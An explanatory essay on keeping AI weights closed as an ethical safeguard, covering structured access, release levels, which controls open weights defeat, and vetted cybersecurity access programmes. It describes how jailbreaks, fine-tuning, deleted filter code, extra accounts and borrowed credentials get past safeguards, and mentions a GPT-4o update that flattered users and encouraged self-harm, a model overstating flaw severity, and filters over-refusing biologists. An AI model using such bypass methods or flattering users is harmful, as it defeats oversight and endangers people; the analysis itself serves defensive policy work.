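# Closed access to AI source code and weights as an ethical safeguard, and what changes with open-weight models

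## What a closed model is and how ethical rules came to rest on it

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or with hosts the developer has chosen, and everyone else can only send the model requests and read the replies. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run it without asking the developer.

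Developers of both closed and open-weight models write ethical rules for them, and these rules commonly forbid uses such as harassment, spam and help with weapons. To enforce the rules, developers may train a model to decline certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, ban people who abuse it, or withdraw it. Many of these controls work only while the developer holds every copy of the model, so keeping it closed is an ethical safeguard as well as a way to protect a product.

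### Weights, code and data

Training sets the values of a model's weights by putting the model through a very large number of examples, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The result is a file. Meta's published model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take at least 810 gigabytes of memory to load, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). That much data fits on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model requires far more equipment. *Beyond Release* estimates that it takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, worth about $200,000, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. People who cannot buy such hardware can often rent it, so the expense probably slows the spread of a published model more than it prevents it.

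A model's source code includes inference code, which loads the weights and runs requests through them, and training code, which produced the weights from the training data. Someone with the weights and some inference code can use the model and alter it. They could also make a new one if they had the training code, the data, and a great deal of money for computing.

People often call any downloadable model "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* counts weights as open source only if they come with the code that produced them and information about the data. Most published models come with neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by international experts, gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta supplies inference code but no training code, and its licence restricts what users may do.

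The distinction matters a lot to researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does. It matters less for ethical control, because releasing the weights alone is enough for the developer to lose control of the model. For that reason, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts a model as open once its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer withholds.

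### One request through a hosted model

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for two hundred reviews of a restaurant, each in the voice of a different customer. The request arrives with a login or, if it comes from another company's software, with a key to the API, the interface that outside programs use to reach the model. Either one ties the request to an account, and the provider can close that account or limit how much it sends.

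The provider's software then usually puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the user mostly cannot see, before the user's words. An input filter, which is a separate program and often a smaller model, checks the text for forbidden content and may block it. If the request passes, inference code runs it through the weights to produce a reply. That reply may be a refusal if the developer has trained the model to decline this kind of request. An output filter checks the reply before it goes back to the user. The order and number of these steps vary between products.

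The provider can also log requests, which reveals patterns that no single request would show. One batch of restaurant reviews might be a classroom exercise, but forty batches in a week, for forty restaurants, probably aren't.

The user can change only the wording of the request. A company that builds a product on the API can add its own instructions and filters. Some providers also let the company fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider controls everything else and can change it at any time.

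The provider of a closed model can also change its rules without telling anyone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a refusal comes from the weights or from the prompts and filters around them. The procedure can also change between versions. In one test of whether a model could tell prime numbers from others, scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper is concerned with what this does to scientific experiments, but it also matters for ethics, because a provider can loosen a rule as quickly and quietly as it can tighten one.

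Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the whole sequence alone. They need no account, and there are no filters or logs unless they install them. Refusal training is built into the weights, but further training can remove it.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the fullest early account of why ethical rules need closed models. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model through controlled interactions instead of handing it over. Shevlane compares this to a laboratory that prints DNA to order. The laboratory screens each order, because some sequences could be used in a weapon, and the customer receives the DNA without operating the printer.

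Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what purpose, and what the system will do for them. Some are built into the software, such as a filter or training that keeps the model from learning a dangerous skill, and others are procedures. A developer who wants to prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from its training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it that way.

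Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own version of it. Shevlane argues for them by considering a developer who builds in every available safeguard and then publishes the weights, code and data. A user can then retrain the model to regain an ability the developer deliberately left out. A user with more resources can repeat the whole training run after editing the formula that scores the model, so that it no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. Vetting customers doesn't help either, since anyone with a copy can pass it on to people who haven't been vetted. The use controls are therefore only as effective as the measures that prevent their removal. At a minimum, these include withholding the weights and training code and defending the servers against theft. They may also include limiting how many requests each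 customer can make, because a patient customer could train an imitation on the model's answers.

A model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that, on the right computer, can write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can give people limited use of the tool without giving them the file.

Shevlane thinks this works far better than publishing some of the information and holding back the rest. Publishing only part of how-to knowledge can't give users enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it in full.

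In principle, a developer could build similar controls into software that runs on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle and considers hosting better suited to structured access, partly because the host can revoke an ability that turns out to be harmful.

One objection to closed access is that it gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the servers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and governments might abuse AI, records that some participants in its workshop saw concentrated power as the biggest threat from the technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead of the developer. Shevlane also argues that publishing a model spreads less power than people suppose, because each user can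 do as they like with the model but has no say in what other users do with it.

The second reply seems right as far as it goes, but a critic of the developer may want exactly that freedom from the developer's decisions. The first reply describes an arrangement that does not exist yet, and until someone builds it, the company that profits from access also decides who should have it.

### Early history, 2018 to 2020

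The practice is older than Shevlane's name for it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* earlier described "central access licensing", in which people use an AI system in remote data centres, under set terms and limits on speed, without receiving the code.

The first well-known case of withholding came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would withhold the weights, training code and dataset because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. Larger ones followed in May and August, with research on misuse in between, and the full model came out in November. OpenAI called this a staged release.

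OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the notice that accompanied the full weights, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The company had withheld those weights for about nine months. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since one would expect little misuse if the release was well managed, but also if the model was never very dangerous.

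In June 2020, OpenAI offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an API, without publishing its weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for its research, few smaller organisations could run models of that size themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily if it could adjust access. Shevlane counts GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, but GPT-2 as only selective disclosure, because nothing stopped people from modifying the versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

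*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), dated the same day as the GPT-3 announcement, made the ethical argument in more general terms. The paper was about the risk of human extinction, and one research direction it proposed was "reimplementation security", which meant preventing individual parties from modifying or rebuilding an AI system where doing so would endanger safety or ethics. Critch and Krueger suggested that developers scramble the code of risky systems before releasing them publicly. For the riskiest systems, they wanted ways for large engineering teams to work without being able to read the full source code. They also recognized that preventing all modification would make a system impossible to repair.

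OpenAI (2024) later reported that hosting its models had helped it and Microsoft detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using the models to help with cyberattacks. If the weights had been published, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with the company. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it is not a neutral source, but the mechanism it describes is difficult to dispute.

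### The range of release options

There are several levels of access between a model that only staff can use and one that anybody can download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and found that large companies had moved towards the closed end after GPT-2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven steps. The table below follows the report's scale, adds one example from Solaiman (GPT-J), and shows in the last column whether the developer can still take the model back.

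| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Yes |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model on the provider's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
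| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Weights, code and data under a restrictive licence | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | No |

Solaiman treats staged release as a separate level, but it is perhaps better seen as a way of moving along the scale. A developer can also limit downloads to approved people. Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because the developer cannot see whether recipients pass the files on. Stability AI, which makes image generators, had planned to offer a hosted version of its Stable Diffusion model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

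The steps on this scale differ greatly in their effect on ethical control. A company that moves from staff-only use to an app, or from an app to an API, can reverse the decision, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete the copies that people have already saved.

Much of the thinking about AI risk developed around models whose release can be reversed. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed an existing framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI for managing the risks of the most advanced models, to see which parts would still work after a model's weights were published. They found that many of its protocols are based on the assumption that the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor how people use it and roll back a release.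 Ethical rules for closed models commonly rest on the same assumption, that whoever wrote the rules still controls every running copy.

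## Finding out which ethical controls depend on a closed model

To find out which of its ethical rules would still work if other people had copies of the model, a developer can review the controls that enforce those rules. For each control, the developer records where it is implemented and who could switch it off with each kind of access.

### Listing the controls

The list has to contain controls, because a rule such as "no fake reviews" stops nobody by itself. To enforce that rule, a provider might train the model to refuse requests for reviews in bulk, filter its replies, and search account records for customers who ask for forty batches a week. Its terms of service might also allow it to close their accounts. The refusals depend on the weights, the filter on the surrounding code, the search on the account system, and the right to close accounts on a contract. Some rules turn out to have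 no control except the contract, and a developer ought to find that out early.

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes "model-based" safeguards, which are hard to separate from the model, from "scaffolding-based" ones, which are external programs such as filters. A third group, "procedural" safeguards, includes identity checks and audits.

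Asking where a control is implemented is a little more exact than asking which technique it uses, because the same technique can be implemented in more than one place. For example, a developer can put a hidden mark in AI-generated text by running extra code alongside the model or by training the model to produce the mark itself. The first kind of mark disappears when someone runs the model with different code, while the second may last until someone retrains the model.

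### Who can switch each control off

A user with chat access can only send messages. A customer with fine-tuning access can also retrain the model on the provider's servers, where the provider can inspect the training examples (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*). Someone with control of the code can change the programs on the machine where the model runs. This person might be an employee, an intruder, or the machine's owner if the software runs locally. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machine with whatever code they like.

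Stealing a copy of the provider's code is a less serious problem than taking control of the code running on its servers. A thief with a copy can study how a filter works, but the filter keeps running on those servers.

Evading a control is also different from switching it off. Someone who finds a wording that gets past a filter has evaded it for that request, but the filter still checks the next one. The table uses "evade" and "switch off" in these senses.

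| Control | Where it sits | Chat access | Fine-tuning access | Control of the code | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | Evade | Weaken or switch off | Weaken | Switch off, with further training |
| Filters | Surrounding code | Evade | Evade | Switch off | Switch off |
| System instructions | Surrounding code | Evade | Weaken | Switch off | Switch off |
| Identity checks | Account system | Evade, with a false or borrowed identity | Same as chat | Switch off | Switch off |
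| Logging | Surrounding code and account system | No | No | Switch off | Switch off |
| Bans | Account system, backed by a contract | Evade, with a new account | Same as chat | Switch off | Switch off |
| Output labels | Surrounding code, sometimes weights | Evade, by editing the output | Weaken, if in the weights | Switch off, if in the code | Switch off; labels in the weights take further training |
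| Updates | The provider's hold on the running copy | No | No | Block, until someone notices | Switch off, by keeping the old version |
| Withdrawal | The provider's hold on every copy | No | No | Block, until someone notices | Switch off |
| Terms of use | Contract | Break, at the risk of a ban | Same as chat | Break | Break, with little risk of detection |

The chat column contains so many evasions because users can get around the safeguards on hosted models. The UK AI Security Institute found that every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, CIR Magazine's summary of the institute's first trends report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, work on both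 closed and open-weight models.

Fine-tuning on the provider's servers mainly affects controls trained into the weights, such as refusals. Tse and colleagues warn that it can override a hosted model's safeguards, so keeping the weights private does not protect refusals if customers are allowed to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. Developers should therefore consider who might disable a control accidentally as well as who might do so deliberately.

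The last column lists a way around every control. Leaving out filters and logs takes no effort, but removing refusals takes some work. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only try to make this as difficult as possible.

Updates and withdrawal work as controls because the provider has the only copies of the model, and they don't fit any of the four places where the other controls sit. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and which the company cannot recall.

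### Three controls that sat in code

Some ethical controls consist of a few lines that a programmer can read, and anyone who can edit those lines can remove or reverse the control. A language model's tendency to refuse isn't contained in any single line of text.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes an experiment with two humanoid robots. One played a human in a guessing game, and the other played her assistant. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons, and only the assistant knew which was correct. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming the "human" would follow its advice.

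The program then scored each predicted outcome for each robot as q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d was the robot's final distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one a metre away scored over 0.99. The assistant took the action with the highest total value, provided the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

One line of code determined how the program calculated that total. In the ethical version, the total was the human's score, and the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct button whenever she headed for the wrong one. When Vanderelst and Winfield changed the line to use the assistant's own score, it went to the correct button itself and ignored her. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, it directed her away from the correct button and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong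 one.

This was a small laboratory demonstration, and the experimenters knew exactly which line to change because they had written the program. The result is still instructive, because the assistant needed the same predictions to help the human as to harm her. A better model of what people want would have made both the ethical and the aggressive versions more effective.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse would require regulation and law. The code that runs the check would presumably also be on the robot, where it could be edited like the rules themselves. A hosted model avoids that weakness by keeping the whole program on the server.

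Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, came with a safety filter that was easy to remove. Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the software included, by default, a classifier to remove unwanted images, and that users could readily adjust its settings. Seger and colleagues report, from correspondence with technical researchers, that a user could remove the filter by deleting one line of inference code. The filter checked images after the model had made them, so the model worked just as well without it.

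Anyone with the weights and enough technical knowledge could write their own inference code without the filter, so users did not need to edit Stability AI's code. Seger and colleagues point out that adding a dangerous ability is harder because it requires suitable training data, computing power and skill. Bundled filters cannot stop someone who wants to remove them, but the UK AI Security Institute considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies that build products on a model.

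Microsoft's researchers withheld DialoGPT's text-generating code as a safeguard against toxic replies. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained the chatbot on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. They had removed replies containing words on a long blocklist and left out many of the forums most likely to be offensive, but the model still sometimes produced toxic replies, which they gave as their reason for withholding the code.

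A language model only calculates how likely each possible next word is. A separate program, the decoder, chooses a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Microsoft's researchers withheld the decoder for DialoGPT (2019), but decoders are fairly standard, and DialoGPT had the same basic design as GPT-2, versions of which were already public. Microsoft's own web page for the project later directed visitors to several replacement decoders by other people, one of them ten lines long.

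The DialoGPT team also ran an invitation-only demonstration with controls on toxic replies, where they could choose the users and keep the controls in place. Anyone with a decoder could run the downloadable model without either protection. Withholding code can protect a model only while the code is hard to replace, and the decoder the team withheld was one of the easiest parts to rewrite.

### How much the layers add

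A developer can also estimate what it would lose without some controls. As an invented example, suppose that refusal training stops 90% of forbidden requests and a filter blocks and flags 95% of the rest. Of 1,000 forbidden requests, the model refuses 900, the filter catches 95, and five succeed. The success rate is 0.5%, and 9.5% of requests are flagged.

Suppose also that the provider closes an account at its third flag. A user whose request is refused loses only time and can try again. Each request that gets past the refusals has a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of a flag. The user loses the account without a success only if the first three of these requests all produce flags, so the chance of succeeding first is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

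The 90% refusal rate does not appear in that formula because, in this example, refusals don't change a persistent user's chance of succeeding before the ban. They only increase the average number of requests needed to reach a success or a ban, from about three if the model never refused to about 29. The provider could cut the chance of success to 1 − 0.995^3, about 1.5%, by treating each refusal as a flag, but this would also close the accounts of innocent people after three refusals.

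Without bans, the filter would mostly delay misuse. Someone who could send 1,000 requests would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bans rely on identity checks. A user who can open ten accounts can collect 30 flags before losing the last account, which raises their chance of success to 1 − 0.95^30, about 79%. They would need more requests, roughly 157 on average, and might leave a long trail of flags for an investigator to follow. But a provider that lets anyone open ten accounts loses most of the protection of its ban.

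If the developer publishes the weights, the model's refusals are the only control left, and nobody tracks failed attempts to get past them. If one harmful request in ten succeeds, a user who makes 20 independent tries has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one success, even without tampering with the model.

### When failures come together

These figures assume that each try is independent of the others, and that the filter works equally well on everything that gets past the refusals. Real failures tend to be related. A request disguised well enough to get past the model's refusals may also get past the filter, especially if both were trained on similar examples. If the filter caught only half of the requests that reached it, 5% of all tries would succeed instead of 0.5%. A user with one account would then have a chance of 1 − 0.5^3, about 88%, of succeeding before the ban, which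 is about the same as with 20 tries on public weights. A developer should therefore test its filter on requests that have already got past the refusals, because results for forbidden requests in general could make the filter look far more effective than it is.

Repeated tries may not be independent either. A 90% refusal rate could mean that the model refuses any given request nine times out of ten, or that it always refuses nine requests in ten and always answers the other one. In the second case, sending the same request 20 times leaves the chance of success at 10%, so the calculation would exaggerate the danger. But people learn from failure and from one another. Tse and colleagues expect ordinary users to rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, and a user who has one that works needs only one try.

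Closed models have an advantage because a provider that learns of a jailbreak can change its filter for all users at once. With public weights, one successful attack can spread permanently. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, as Tse and colleagues describe, and people without those skills can then download it, regardless of how often the original model refused harmful requests.

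One developer's release can also weaken another developer's closed model. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to produce jailbreaks automatically. The jailbreaks also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. These models are all several generations old, so a developer would have to test whether attacks still carry over to its current model. The question belongs on its list either way, because a refusal rate measured today could fall when somebody else publishes a model.

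### Hidden assumptions in a risk framework

The same check works on a written policy. Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.ai, applied a similar check to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, guidelines by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, to find its assumptions of developer control.

The clearest case was models whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards. For these, the guidelines relied on checking users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deployed the model. Tse and colleagues found that all three required the developer to control the interface between the users and the model. Publishing the weights would therefore remove all three at once, leaving none as a backup for the others.

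Tse and colleagues found a less obvious assumption in how developers measure danger, which is that a model's safeguards will stay in place. The developer of a closed model can test it as customers will use it, with system instructions, refusals and monitoring. Users of an open-weight model can remove these safeguards, so the same test wouldn't show what the model could do without them. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by retraining them. They also point out that a company's risk committees and review boards have no authority over outsiders who later alter or host its model.

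The finding is more credible because Concordia AI was correcting guidelines it had helped to write. Z.ai publishes model weights and has an interest in showing that companies can do so responsibly, but that interest hardly explains a finding that so many existing safeguards would stop working.

Tse and colleagues also warn against overstating the contrast with closed models. People have misused closed models through their ordinary interfaces, and even a provider that monitors its API sees only a small part of what its customers' products do. A company that lists "oversight of deployment" among its controls should find out how much of that deployment it can see.

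## Setting the terms of access and enforcing them

How much of its model's use a developer can see depends first on who gets access. The developer of a closed model can restrict it to its own staff, admit outsiders it has vetted, sell access to anyone with a payment card, or let customers train their own versions on its servers. It then has to enforce its terms, usually with several controls that catch different violations at different speeds.

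### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can reverse | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | All use, if it keeps records | Any use | Any access it has given | Outsiders cannot use the model |
| Vetted access | Who the customers are and what they ask | Requests outside the agreed purpose | Access, for one customer or for all | Paperwork, waiting, stored data, and rejection for some |
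| Public app or API | Accounts and requests, but little about the people behind them | Requests that its filters recognise | Access, and changes to the model | Wrongly refused requests |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The same, plus the training examples | Training on data it recognises as harmful | The altered copy, by deleting it | Checks on their data, and delays |

Under any of these arrangements, the developer can close an account in seconds, but the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced.

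A developer can also offer one model on two sets of terms. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass some requests to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fine-tuning gives customers some of the control that the developer meant to retain by keeping the model closed, because their examples change the weights and can undo some of the refusal training. The provider still holds the altered copy, so it can filter the copy's inputs and outputs and delete it if necessary.

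Once a customer fine-tunes a model, though, much of what the provider learned from testing no longer applies. The original model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a fine-tuned copy will refuse, and a provider with thousands of fine-tuning customers can't have experts spend a day attacking each copy. Inspecting the training examples helps only partly, because harmless data can weaken refusals too. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used providers' own fine-tuning services. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, warns that these services may introduce weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

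A cautious provider could limit fine-tuning to customers it has vetted, and automatically test each fine-tuned model on a set of forbidden requests before deploying it. For serious risks, it should probably rely on filters that are separate from the model's weights.

### Checking the customer

Developers have used vetting particularly in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same help. A company may have to try breaking into its own servers to find out whether someone else could, and a request for help with this doesn't by itself show who owns the servers.

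OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026 under a programme announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May the programme had three levels of access, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how they handle the same requests. When asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known software flaw, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help check for affected systems instead, while the version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration. The defenders' version refused the next request, which was to try the attack on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests, wrote a program for attacking live servers and used it to break into a local test service.

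OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because it had mainly trained the model to be more permissive. With a more permissive model, safety depends heavily on choosing the right customers. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, many of whom had found that leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the new model can find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed a more capable model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed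 in testing.

Anthropic's rules show what an identity check can involve. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
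| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

Only organisations can apply for the upper two tiers. They must attest to security measures that include background checks. Red Team applicants must also provide evidence of their work, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

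The rules also limit how members can share their access. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and it can't yet offer them a product that lets them prompt the model themselves. Without these limits, one vetted company could give access to thousands of unvetted people.

### Project Glasswing

The Cyber Verification Program's top tier has absorbed Project Glasswing, an earlier and much smaller scheme. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations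 that build or maintain such software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

A follow-up in May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. The model was therefore quite good at finding flaws but often overstated their severity.

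Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and they had fixed 75. Many reports were recent, and some fixes may not have been counted, but several maintainers were so short of time that they asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

The pace of repairs matters because the defenders' advantage was bound to be temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had already argued that Project Glasswing bought time for trusted defenders but did not stop such abilities from spreading. By September, OpenAI had released Astra with extra restrictions. OpenAI considers the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without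 a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The scheme also left most defenders out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and that by early June Anthropic had extended it to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It chose partners whose software many people depend on, which seems a reasonable way to ration access. But a small hospital running old software had to wait for others to fix that software.

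Vetting an organisation doesn't mean vetting everyone who can use its login. A few members of a private online forum reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that they reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that they had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The group was apparently harmless, but its members had gained access without being vetted.

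### Filters

Once a customer has access, filters check each request and reply. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First version | Version of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
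| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two results against attacks come from different kinds of test, so they don't show how much stronger the new version is. The other rows are easier to compare. They matter because *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new version, describes the first version's drawbacks as an obstacle to using it in practice.

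The first version checked requests and replies separately, so it could miss harmful replies that looked harmless without the request. A filter that read both together cut successful attacks by more than half, but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic reduced the computing needed by adding a much lighter first check, which reuses calculations the model already makes as it writes. This check can flag harmless exchanges fairly often without disrupting users, because it only passes them to the stronger filter.

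In practice, a developer may block far more than these figures suggest. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. Fable 5 came out about a week later. Anthropic had made the release possible partly by setting the filters to block very broadly, and it said they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks (The Hacker News, 2026), so the share of sessions with a wrong one must be lower. It is also a share of sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% above.

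In one of Anthropic's own tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to get around them. The Hacker News also reports that an outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests. That is better evidence, but it doesn't cover longer conversations.

Biologists bore much of the burden of the broad filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. An August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. This mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so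 Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

A wrong refusal can be confusing as well as inconvenient. The filters also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, even when the model hasn't written anything. The charge is meant to make attacks on the filters more expensive, but it also applies to biologists with innocent questions.

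Anthropic at first hid its safeguards against certain requests about building advanced language models, so some users couldn't tell when a filter had intervened. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's later explanation that hidden filters could be narrower because attackers couldn't easily probe them. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the interventions visible. It was right to do so, because customers can't complain about a refusal they don't know about, and complaints help a provider find its mistakes.

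### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. It looks for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests, and it has found one in every system it has tested. In a comparison of two leading models released six months apart, the first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

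Both tests were about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. A model's general ability hardly predicted how well it resisted attack, and AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

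Later results are mixed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

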